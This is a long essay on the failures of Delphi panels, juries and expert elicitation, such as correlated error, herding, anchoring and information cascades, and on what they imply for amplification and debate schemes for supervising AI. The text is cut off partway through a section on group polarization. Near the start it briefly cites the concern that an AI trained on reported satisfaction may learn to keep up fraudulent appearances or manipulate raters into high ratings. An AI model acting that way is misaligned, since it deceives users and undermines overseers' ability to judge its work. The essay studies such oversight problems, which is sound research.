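# How structured human deliberation protocols fail, and what that means for amplification schemes

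## Amplification schemes and structured group judgment

An amplification scheme is a method for supervising an AI system that may be more capable than the people in charge of it. It combines many bounded judgments, each made by one person with little time and only part of the relevant information, into an answer that none of those people could give alone. Developers use that answer to train the system or check its work. Two of the best-known proposals, iterated amplification and debate, date from 2018.

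People were pooling limited judgments long before amplification schemes were proposed. Delphi panels collect forecasts through repeated questionnaires, juries decide court cases, and formal expert elicitation supplies probabilities for risk assessments when data are scarce. Each procedure has documented failures. These failures matter for AI oversight because amplification schemes depend on human judges, but the experiments that introduced them used software instead.

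### Why one reviewer is not enough

Training a model requires a way to score its output. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can score the label on a photograph, but neither can score some other tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. It calls such tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither perform them nor take in enough of the material to judge an attempt. A person may also lack the necessary expertise. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and that some questions need more specialisms than any one person has.

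Developers could wait to see how a decision turns out, but for one such as the design of a transit system, that takes about ten years. They could also reward something easier to measure, but Christiano and colleagues warn that a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Their alternative is decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions, answering them separately and combining the answers.

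### Iterated amplification

The method needs a person, H, and a model in training, X. One cycle runs as follows:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H then asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H reads the subanswers and composes an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train X to give that final answer when it receives only the original question.

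The cycle then starts again with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so it learns only the simple answers that H can give without its help. Once X can supply those, H can answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. To save human time, the developers also train a second model to imitate H's part of the work, and this model produces the examples X learns from.

To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, H might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The cost question divides again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the construction question into finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs. The questions at the bottom, which a judge answers directly, are called leaf questions. Combining the answers requires value judgments as well as arithmetic, such as how to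 weigh costs now against costs decades away. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn those values along with the facts.

Step 4 is a form of distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers of a slower process, here a tree of judgments, without going through that process. The developers discard the tree, and the trained model may reach its answers by a quite different route. The model can therefore learn an error in the combined answer without learning the steps that produced it.

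Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five toy problems, among them finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 and applying the same reshuffling of 64 items many times. The model learned all five almost as fast as a model that trained directly on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the part that splits questions, whereas direct training took tens of millions of examples. That part was a hand-written program rather than a person, so the experiment is good evidence that the training loop can be stable but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't test whether people can split real questions usefully. OpenAI and the non-profit research group Ought later ran trials with people.

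The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy does. A small improvement is enough, since ten copies that do 10% better than one still provide something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to organising a team of people, but expect it to be easier because coordinating copies of X does not involve managing incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences. These advantages do not prevent mistakes that well-meaning colleagues share. They also do not change H, who, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, initially has to combine the answers.

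### HCH and debate

The ideal behind the cycle is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they could consult the machine too. This produces a tree in which the person asks copies of themselves, who ask further copies, and so on. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described HCH as one model of a good answer, namely what a human would say after more thought and with more resources. Nobody can build HCH, but one worry about it is that the same person fills every position in the tree, so any blind spot they have is repeated throughout.

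In 2018, Ought described how different people could staff a finite version. Each participant works in a separate workspace for a short time, such as 15 minutes. Participants see only their own question and the answers to any subquestions they ask, and they have a budget to divide among those subquestions. Ought also proposed reusing an earlier answer when the same situation recurred, which saves labour but also repeats any mistake in that answer. Ought's example of a hard case was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has built up concepts over many easier exercises, and it is unclear how a chain of people with 15 minutes each would replace that learning.

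Debate uses the same kind of tree in a different way. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and only experiments can settle whether it is.

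"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first cannot rebut this, Bali wins, although nobody has discussed beaches or the weather. The full case for an answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, too large to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path down that tree. If both sides choose their strongest moves, the path is evidence about the unexplored branches.

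Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can only do a quick check of a finished answer can settle questions in the class NP. The same judge can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect debaters. PSPACE is widely believed to be much larger than NP and includes perfect play in board games of limited length. Recursion through a tree of subquestions also reaches PSPACE, so in theory amplification and debate can settle similar questions. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels.

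### Delphi panels, juries and expert elicitation

*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) sorts group procedures by how much information members exchange and how much influence they have over the final decision.

The Delphi method restricts how panellists exchange views. They answer a questionnaire separately, and a facilitator sends back a summary of the answers, which may be only the median or may include people's reasons. Panellists then answer again, without ever learning who said what, and the rounds continue until the answers mostly stop changing. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, an account of trials at the RAND Corporation, Dalkey (1968) lists three features of the method: unattributed opinions, controlled feedback, and a statistical score as the group's answer. The score is usually an average or median that gives each panellist equal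 weight.

Jurors hear the same evidence in the same courtroom, discuss it face to face and know who holds which view. They then vote, and many criminal courts require a unanimous verdict. The classic argument for deciding by vote is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cite as a reason for both hope and caution about teams of judges. If eleven people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, that figure falls to about 25%. The theorem assumes independent votes, but jurors can influence one another while they deliberate.

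In expert elicitation, analysts ask experts for probability distributions over an unknown quantity, usually after giving them a common set of evidence. The procedures differ mainly in how they combine the experts' judgments. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) summarises the three methods in the European Food Safety Authority's guidance. In the Sheffield method, the experts reach a joint judgment through discussion. In the Cooke method, analysts combine the experts' separate answers by formula, giving more weight to experts who have performed better. In the authority's version of Delphi, experts answer individually and receive feedback between rounds, and analysts weight all the experts equally.

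Panellists, jurors and experts in these procedures all answer the same question, but judges in an amplification tree answer different ones. The judge one level up uses their own judgment to combine the answers.

### The error of an averaged judgment

Suppose n judges estimate the same number and someone takes the plain average. Each judge's error has two parts. The bias b is common to all of them. The rest is the judge's own deviation, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' deviations. The bias passes into the average unchanged. The deviations partly cancel, and the variance of their average is (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²], which simplifies to σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]. The expected squared error of the average is therefore:

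b² + σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, builds a model of committees, hiring panels and juries of language models on the same variance term. With b = 3 and σ = 10, the formula gives these values:

| Judges | Squared error, ρ = 0.2 | Squared error, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 109 |
| 5 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 | 37 | 19 |
| 100 | 29.8 | 10 |
| No limit | 29 | 9 |

When judges' errors correlate at only 0.2, a hundred judges bring the error down from 109 to 29.8, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 29. Five judges with independent errors would reach that level. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, make the general point that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Arbuzov gives an extreme case, in which twelve evaluators whose individual biases correlate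 at 0.9 remove those biases about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their random noise largely averages out, so the panel grows more confident while staying almost as biased as one member.

Both b and ρ describe error that judges share. A panel with b = 3 overshoots by 3 on average over many questions, and a designer who knew the right answers to some of them could measure the bias and subtract it. Correlated deviations are harder to correct because the judges tend to err together, too high on one question and too low on the next. Both kinds of error are systematic in the sense that averaging across judges doesn't remove them. Only the last term of the formula, σ²(1−ρ)/n, is random error that shrinks as judges are added.

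Pooling judgments is still usually worthwhile. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, found that a weighted average of a group's judgments almost always has a lower expected squared error than its best member's judgments, even when the members are biased, unless the group can identify that member with certainty. The most useful person to add to a panel is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's. In their reanalysis of a sports-betting experiment, the crowd did better than its individual members but was still not particularly accurate. When pooled judgments are used to train an AI system, the remaining error matters more than the improvement because the model learns that error.

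In iterated amplification the assistants are copies of one model, so they are likely to make similar errors. Two 2025 studies, by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, found that errors correlate even between different language models, and more strongly for more capable models (both cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 2026).

### Herding, anchoring, fatigue and aggregation artifacts

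Herding means moving towards other people's answers because others gave them, without new evidence, and it raises ρ. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite experiments by Lorenz and others in which people who could see each other's predictions gave more correlated ones, and note that this can worsen the crowd's performance. The damage depends on where people converge. If a hundred judges from the example above all moved to the group's average, its error would stay at 29.8 and only the visible disagreement would disappear. If they all adopted the first speaker's answer, the panel's error would go back to 109.

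Anchoring is the pull of a number or answer that a judge sees before judging. An anchor that everyone sees changes b. If it pushes every judge 5 points further in the direction of the existing bias, b rises from 3 to 8 and the floor rises from 29 to 84. Anchors that differ at random from judge to judge would mostly increase σ, and averaging would remove much of the harm.

Fatigue is a fall in the care or completeness of judgments as their number or duration grows, and it can affect several terms in the formula. Suppose it adds independent noise that doubles each judge's σ to 20. The error of a ten-person panel rises from 37 to 67, but that of a hundred-person panel rises only from 29.8 to 32.8, because the new noise averages out over more judges. It is worse if tired judges all fall back on the same default answer, because that shared error becomes part of b. Judges who drop out reduce n,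 and if they think differently from those who stay, b changes too.

An aggregation artifact is a feature of the pooled answer that comes from the pooling rule rather than the judges' beliefs. Unequal weighting can produce one, and the formula still covers this case, with the sum of the squared weights replacing 1/n. Giving half the total weight to one ordinary member of a hundred-person panel raises the panel's error from 29.8 to 49.2.

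The formula does not cover artifacts from rules that do not average the judgments. These include majority and unanimity rules, as well as three that Arbuzov analyses: taking the highest judgment, accepting everything that meets a threshold, and ranking. If ten unbiased judges with independent errors and σ = 10 value the same item and the highest figure wins, that figure is about 15 too high on average. When a developer samples many answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, that score tends to be too high for the same reason.

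The formula also does not cover how a tree combines its subanswers. In the toy problems of Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each added level, because a correct answer at one level needed several correct answers from the level below. If an answer depends on five subanswers, each independently right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time.

### Research on the judges themselves

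In 2019, Irving and Askell called on social scientists to help answer these questions. Language models could not yet debate in ordinary prose, so they proposed experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge, on questions where the experimenters knew the answer and the judge did not. They suspected that debate had a threshold that depended on the judge. Debates could end up unbiased if judges give up a bias once somebody points it out, but judges who like to hear the bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it, and training would then make things worse. Irving and Askell called this threshold an intuition and did not know which side of it people fall on. They also wanted to know, among other things, whether training improves judges, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether teams do better than individuals, with Delphi as their example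 of a structured team.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds on this list. It asks how developers can train a model well on ratings from people who make systematic errors and know less about the task than the model does. Several of its problems come from the study of groups: whether to weight raters by their confidence, whether to pool several raters, whether to let them talk before they rate, and how much time to allow them. It also calls for trials of oversight protocols with human participants standing in for models that are not yet capable enough, and for tests of whether small changes in the input produce large changes in the result. The agenda is part of a wider fund, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. AISI described a similar programme in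 2026 as unlikely. Institute staff have also sought to bring in psychologists directly. The workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists anchoring among the distortions in the human feedback behind current AI systems.

Other AISI researchers doubt that the existing schemes can cope with shared error. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe that these schemes assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, and that the schemes have no satisfactory way to recombine answers whose uncertainties are correlated. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model is safe. The papers are reassuring if treated as independent evidence, but they all fail if they rest on the same mistaken assumption. Irving and colleagues raised part of this problem in 2018,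 when they wrote that debate handles several lines of evidence well if they combine by something as simple as addition, but that it was unclear whether debate would do so in general. Bowkis and colleagues mention Delphi among the ways to improve the human judgments used in such a scheme, but they expect such measures to fall short because, they argue, human judgment is fundamentally limited.

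## Delphi panels: RAND's 1968 experiments and tests with falsified feedback

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method to collect what a group knows without holding a meeting. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three problems with face-to-face discussion. The person who talks most has a lot of influence, although talkative people are not especially knowledgeable. Much of the conversation serves the interests of individuals or the group and has little to do with the question. Members feel pressure to agree.

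After each round of a typical RAND exercise, the organisers sent panellists the median answer to each question and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In practical studies, they often also asked panellists with extreme answers for their reasons, then edited these and circulated them. The median of the last round became the group's answer.

Anonymity limits the influence of dominant individuals because nobody knows whose answer is whose. Controlled feedback keeps out irrelevant talk because the organisers choose what goes back to the panel. The statistical score reduces the pressure to agree because every panellist's answer counts towards the group's, even if the answers remain far apart. None of these features stops panellists from moving towards the median simply because it is the median.

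### The experiments with almanac questions

Dalkey guessed in 1969 that well over a hundred Delphi studies were recently finished, under way or planned. Many of them forecast technological developments, so nobody could check the answers for years. RAND therefore tested the method on questions with known answers. Starting in spring 1968, it paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures that appear in almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students did not know these figures but had enough general knowledge to guess. Two answers to the same question often differed by a factor of ten thousand.

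The table shows on how many questions the group median became more or less accurate in several of the experiments.

| Between the two answers | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback of median and quartiles (11 groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| A day's break without feedback (one group) | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Half an hour's break without feedback (one group) | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Discussion in twos and threes, after a round of feedback (one group) | 9 | 3 | 8 |

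A split as uneven as 89 improvements to 51 deteriorations would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if feedback were equally likely to improve or harm the median. No group had more deteriorations than improvements. But the gains were small, and the median stayed the same on more than a third of the questions. When the first median was close to the truth, feedback tended to move it away. Dalkey suggested skipping the second round for such questions, if organisers could find a way to identify them.

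The two groups that reconsidered their answers without feedback did not improve, which suggests that improvement came from the feedback. But this evidence is thin. When both groups later received the usual feedback, one group's median improved on nine questions and worsened on five, while the other's improved on six and worsened on six.

RAND's comparison with face-to-face discussion was also small. Ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered half of 20 questions in discussion and the other half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire produced the more accurate answer on 13 questions and the discussion on 7. If the two methods were equally accurate, the questionnaire would still do better on at least 13 of the 20 questions about 13% of the time. Dalkey accepted that the result was not statistically significant on its own, but gave it more weight because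 other experiments had similar results. In one of them, by Campbell, Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indicators more accurately than groups that could talk freely, and two less accurately.

### The pull of the median

The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, and the bigger the change tended to be. Dalkey called this the "pull of the median". He also found a much weaker pull towards the truth. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the right answer moved more, although nobody had told them that answer. Dalkey concluded that the group had some relevant knowledge that had not affected its first answers.

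Moving towards the median does not by itself change the median, so Dalkey explained the improvement by distinguishing holdouts, who keep their first answer, from swingers, who change it. The holdouts tended to be more accurate in the first round. When swingers move towards the group's average, they bring that average closer to the holdouts' answers.

Suppose four holdouts average 100 and six swingers average 200, so the group averages 160. If the swingers move halfway towards the group average, their own average falls to 180 and the group's falls to 148. If the true figure is 110, the group's error shrinks from 50 to 38. If the true figure is 180, the error grows from 20 to 32. Feedback helps if the people who refuse to move are right, and the procedure does not check whether they are.

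The model accounts for only part of the improvement. The whole group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions before feedback and on 125 afterwards, and movement towards the average cannot explain that increase. RAND also could not find the better panellists by asking how confident they were, because students who rated themselves highly did no better as a subgroup than the whole group. The group's average confidence was more informative, because errors were smaller on questions where it was high.

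In the first round, the average error was roughly proportional to the spread of the answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning of error. After feedback, the spread narrowed a lot but the error fell only a little. An organiser who judged the second-round answers by their spread would have expected them to be more accurate than they were. Dalkey wrote that there was good reason to say that "too much convergence has occurred".

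Circulating reasons did not help. In one experiment where panellists saw each other's reasons in later rounds, accuracy peaked in the second round and then fell, though there was no comparison group. In another, a group that wrote and received reasons improved no more than a group that received only the figures. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) reports tests of two other kinds of feedback. Telling panellists where their own answer ranked in the group, instead of showing them the median, brought no improvement. Adding a relevant fact to the usual figures made the answers significantly more accurate, and panellists changed their answers more often. The fact was new evidence from outside the group, whereas the reasons in the earlier experiments were further opinions from people with much the same general knowledge.

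In a side experiment on time limits, RAND found that students' average error was lowest when they had about 30 seconds per question, and slightly higher at one or two minutes. Dalkey warned against applying this to harder questions or to people who have to absorb new information. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long a judge in an amplification scheme needs if the judge has to read a document before answering.

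### Tests with falsified feedback

Panellists who receive genuine feedback may move towards the median because they are learning from other people's knowledge or because they are following the group. Researchers can separate these influences by sending panellists an invented median, which contains no knowledge.

In an experiment reported in 1977, two groups of thirty US Air Force officers, all studying for a business degree, judged thirty statements of fact. One group received false statistics on fifteen statements and the other on the remaining fifteen, so each group served as a comparison for the other. The false statistics were highly effective at moving the officers' answers toward those the experimenter wanted, and further rounds moved them closer. A similar study using statements about values had much the same results.

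Tolon's *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique* (2005) also tested false feedback, using a task panellists could work out for themselves. People with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes and received a false group answer. Most moved towards it, and the effect again grew with each round. Tolon concluded that expertise in a subject is not enough to make someone a good Delphi panellist.

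The officers who received false statistics became less confident overall, but the confidence of Tolon's panellists mostly rose. Organisers therefore can't rely on falling confidence as a sign of faulty feedback.

These panellists may have been acting reasonably, since they believed the figures came from their colleagues, and a real median from a competent group is worth taking into account. The experiments mainly show how much panellists trust the summary they receive. Anonymity protects them from a domineering colleague, but it also prevents them from checking the summary with one another. This gives the organiser more influence over the panel than any single member would have in a meeting. A person in an amplification scheme who combines subanswers without seeing the work behind them must trust whatever produced them in the same way.

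### Information cascades

People can follow each other into error even if everyone is honest and reasons correctly. Economists call this an information cascade, and a simple game with two urns shows how it happens. One urn contains two red balls and one blue, and the other contains two blue and one red. Someone chooses an urn by tossing a coin. Players then take turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it is. A player who relies only on their own ball is right two times in three.

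The first player names the urn that matches their ball. The second player does the same, because if their ball contradicts the first player's guess, the evidence is even and they may as well trust their own ball. If both say "red", the third player can infer that both drew red balls. Even if the third player draws a blue one, the evidence is two to one for the red urn, so they should say "red" too. The fourth player knows that the third would have said "red" whatever they drew, so they learn nothing from that guess. The fourth player is therefore in the same position as the third, and everyone who follows will say "red".

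The first two players are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or one time in nine. They are both right four times in nine. In the other four-ninths of cases they disagree, their guesses cancel out and the next player starts afresh. In the long run, one cascade in five settles on the wrong urn. If 101 players instead wrote down the colour of their ball and somebody counted, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Players in a cascade have just as much information between them, but their guesses reveal almost none of it.

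A cascade can break if somebody reveals evidence as well as a guess. If the third player shows everyone their blue ball, a fourth player who also draws blue has two balls supporting each answer and no reason to copy the earlier guesses. This fits RAND's finding that a relevant fact improved the answers when more opinions had not.

Delphi's first round prevents the cascade in this game because everyone answers before seeing anyone else's answer. The separate workspaces Ought proposed for an amplification tree do the same for people working on different questions. Delphi's protection ends when participants receive the feedback, and their later answers partly repeat the first-round median. An organiser who counts those answers as new independent votes makes the same mistake the fifth player would make by counting the third and fourth guesses as evidence.

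### Sackman's critique and the 1999 review

RAND published the best-known attack on its own method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that institutions, companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established that it was sound. He called the consensus it produced "specious". He thought that showing panellists the median in effect told them the "correct" answer, and that holdouts eventually gave in to spare everyone another tedious round.

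Sackman compared Delphi with a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People in a dark room looked at a fixed point of light, which seems to drift when nothing around it is visible. Their estimates of the movement differed widely when they were alone, but converged within a few rounds when they could hear each other. Delphi panels also converge within three or four rounds, and Sackman argued that group suggestion explains both.

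The comparison shows that people can agree without having learnt anything, but not that Delphi panels learn nothing. Sherif's light never moved, so his subjects could only agree on an illusion, whereas RAND's questions had right answers and the medians moved towards them more often than away. Sackman concluded that most Delphi results are unreliable, but he described this conclusion as suggested, not proven.

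Sackman's criticism of the face-to-face comparisons is stronger. RAND had chosen its discussion leaders at random, and Campbell's discussion groups had no leaders and had to keep to a fixed timetable. He considered this an unfair test of a well-run meeting. He cited a study by Farquhar in which face-to-face groups did substantially better than Delphi groups at a complicated software estimate. He also objected to hasty answers. While taking part in a Delphi study for Bell Canada, he timed himself and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or one every 19 seconds.

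The agreement a study reports also depends on how its organisers measure it. Suppose they declare a consensus when at least 70% of panellists give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If everyone answers by tossing a coin, a panel of 10 will reach this threshold 34% of the time and a panel of 30 only 4% of the time. With 50 questions, the smaller panel would reach consensus on about 17 by chance. Dropouts can also create an apparent consensus. If six of ten panellists say yes, there is no consensus, but if two who said no leave before the next round, the yes share rises to 75% even though nobody has changed their mind.

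Studies that measure accuracy avoid this problem. In their 1999 review of such experiments, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi did better than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

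These results count against Sackman's suggestion that the method is worthless, but they do not contradict his main point about consensus, because a panel can become slightly more accurate and far more unanimous at the same time, as RAND's did. The tally also counts every study equally, whatever the size of the difference. Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs in important ways from the original concept, which makes it hard to generalise about the method.

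### When social influence helps

Later experiments tested when seeing other people's answers improves a group's judgment. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts about Swiss geography, immigration and crime. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, they saw nothing, the group's average or everyone's individual estimates. The experimenters paid for accuracy in each round and offered no reward for agreement.

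When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged, but the error of the group's answer did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, so someone consulting the group would have been more likely to look for it in the wrong place. The students still became more confident than those who had not seen other people's estimates.

A statistical identity shows how this can happen. The squared error of a group's average answer equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose two people estimate 80 and 140, and the truth is 100. Their squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000. The variance of their answers is 900, so the squared error of their average, 110, is 100. If both then change their answer to 110, the variance falls to zero and the average individual squared error falls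 from 1,000 to 100, but the group's squared error is still 100.

Both sides of the argument that followed could therefore be right. Farrell reanalysed the Zurich data and pointed out that individual estimates had improved. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that such improvement can imply "collective tunnel vision". Seeing the average is useful to a person who wants a better answer for themselves, but an organiser who will pool the answers anyway gains nothing unless the average itself improves.

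Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of two kinds of network. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's estimates became more accurate. In centralised networks, where one person was visible to all the others, the estimates were as likely to get worse as better, because that person's errors spread to everyone.

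Their explanation resembles Dalkey's account of holdouts. Suppose each person's new answer is a weighted average of their old answer and those of their contacts. In a decentralised network, the group average stays where it started if everyone gives their own answer the same weight, but moves towards the more accurate people if they give their own answers more weight. Becker and colleagues found that more accurate people did respond less to others. In a later experiment with financial forecasts, however, groups converged on their original average without improving it.

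*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes to use this difference by accounting for how strongly each person resists influence. This works only if stubborn people tend to be right. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes questions where this condition fails. Many people answered them confidently but wrongly, and sharing answers made the problem worse. This is the second case in the worked example above, where the swingers pull the group towards mistaken holdouts.

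The effect of social influence also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. Where estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle, equal influence gave better results. Where a few people made enormous guesses, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because a few wild guesses can dominate a plain average and the person who happens to have extra influence is unlikely to have made one.

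The Zurich experiment gives an example of this skew. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006. The students' median first estimate was 170, but their mean was 838. Students in one condition received the mean as feedback, so they were influenced by a number that was largely an artifact of averaging. The feedback happened to improve their estimates slightly, because most were too low and the inflated mean pulled them up. RAND's panels received medians, which a few wild guesses barely affect. This difference is one reason to be careful about applying the Zurich results to Delphi.

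Bolger and colleagues argue that researchers should study individual panellists more closely. A panel can improve on its first answers only if some members change their minds for the better, and researchers can study that by showing one person a set of opinions, without assembling a group. In their forecasting experiment, they varied the number and diversity of the opinions. People were more likely to change their forecasts when they saw a small or large number of opinions than a medium number, but the number had no effect on how much their forecasts improved.

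## Juries: 509 mock panels and 367 felony trials

Jurors argue face to face, which Delphi organisers try to prevent. Researchers can rarely watch them. In 1955 a research team recorded several federal juries, and the protest that followed led the federal government and most US states to bar outsiders from jury deliberations.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from mock juries, whose members consider an invented or simplified case. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, 136 of which used mock juries. A researcher can give the same case to many mock juries and record what each member thought beforehand, which no court could allow. But the typical study gave its juries 30 minutes, and nobody's money or freedom depended on the result. Surveys of real jurors avoid these problems, but they rely on memory, and no two real juries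 hear the same case.

### The Phoenix experiment

One of the largest mock-jury studies concerned punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation as a punishment and a deterrent. For *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman put 3,048 citizens of Phoenix, Arizona, into 509 juries, nearly all with six members, and gave each jury one of 15 personal injury cases. The jurors watched an actor read out the case, read it themselves and wrote down their own judgment. They then had half an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

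Every jury did this twice, once choosing a sum of money and once rating the punishment the defendant deserved from 0 (none) to 8 (extremely severe). The order varied between juries. In all 15 cases the defendant was a company with annual profits of $100 million to $200 million that already had to pay $200,000 in compensation. The main analysis covers the 401 juries that reached both verdicts in time.

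In one case, a five-year-old swallowed most of a bottle of allergy tablets because the childproof cap was faulty. The manufacturer had knowingly ignored a federal rule on safety caps. The median juror, deciding alone, would have awarded $1 million, while the median jury awarded $4 million. The table compares this case with five others.

| Injured person | Mean rating, alone | Mean rating, juries | Median award, alone | Median award, juries |
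|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor, when a container of molten sulphur failed | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Child who swallowed allergy tablets | 5.15 | 5.28 | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Driver hit by a train | 4.05 | 4.18 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Man who used a baldness cure | 2.71 | 2.48 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Secretary exposed to radiation from a monitor | 2.56 | 1.93 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
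| Child burned while playing with matches | 1.10 | 0.77 | $0 | $0 |

Discussion moved the ratings away from the middle of the scale, up in serious cases and down in minor ones. Awards rose steeply in serious cases but hardly moved in minor ones. Schkade and colleagues state in their introduction that small awards became smaller, but in their own figures the median awards in the five least serious cases averaged $25,000 for individuals and $30,000 for juries. They suggest that the jurors' underlying judgments did soften, but that awards already close to zero had no room to fall. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), the published version of the study, calls the change in awards a "severity shift" and describes a fall only in the low ratings.

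In 21% of cases (27% in a later book by members of the same research programme), the jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had written down beforehand. An average can never exceed the highest figure in a group, and can equal it only if everyone agrees, so those juries were not averaging their members' opinions, even roughly.

### How predictable the juries were

Schkade and colleagues also concluded that deliberation made awards less predictable. Jury awards had a standard deviation of $14.1 million, against $2.7 million for the medians of the jurors' individual awards. To test whether a different jury would have reached a similar result, they repeatedly drew one jury at random for each of the 15 cases and compared the sets of verdicts. Ratings in two such sets correlated at 0.69 but awards at only 0.24, so the award depended far more on which jury heard the case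 than on the facts of the case.

Jury awards varied more mostly because they were larger. Larger sums vary by more dollars, and the relation between the average award in a case and its spread was the same for juries as for individuals. In proportional terms, juries were closer together. In the allergy tablets case, the middle 80% of individual awards ran from $50,000 to $10 million, a ratio of 200. For juries it ran from $1 million to $50 million, a ratio of 50. The spread in dollars matters to a company that has to pay the award, but someone studying how well groups judge should look at both the dollar and the proportional spread.

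Differences between the 15 cases accounted for 34% of the variation in individual ratings and 53% of the variation in jury ratings, so a jury distinguished serious cases from minor ones more consistently than one person did. Averaging six independent ratings should have done better still. If the other 66% of the variation in individual ratings comes from differences between individuals, averaging reduces that part to 11%, and the share that comes from the cases rises to 34/(34 + 11), or about 76%. By this measure, a six-person jury did only about as well as the average of two independent ratings.

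### Group polarization

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Unlike herding, which pulls people towards the middle of the group, polarization moves the middle itself. In the formula for an averaged judgment, polarization changes the bias b, so adding more jurors to the same discussion would not remove it.

Researchers in the early 1960s first noticed that groups chose riskier options than their members had chosen alone. Later experiments found that groups of initially cautious people became more cautious, and that the same pattern held for opinions about politics, race and guilt. But when experimenters draw a group equally from two opposite extremes, its members tend to move towards each other, and many individual juries in Phoenix did not polarize.

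Schkade and colleagues discuss two explanations, both well supported by evidence. One is social comparison. People like to think of themselves as a little bolder, or a little more outraged by wrongdoing, than those around them, so when they learn where others stand, they shift their own views to stay ahead. In support of this, people's views become more extreme when they learn what others think, even without discussion.

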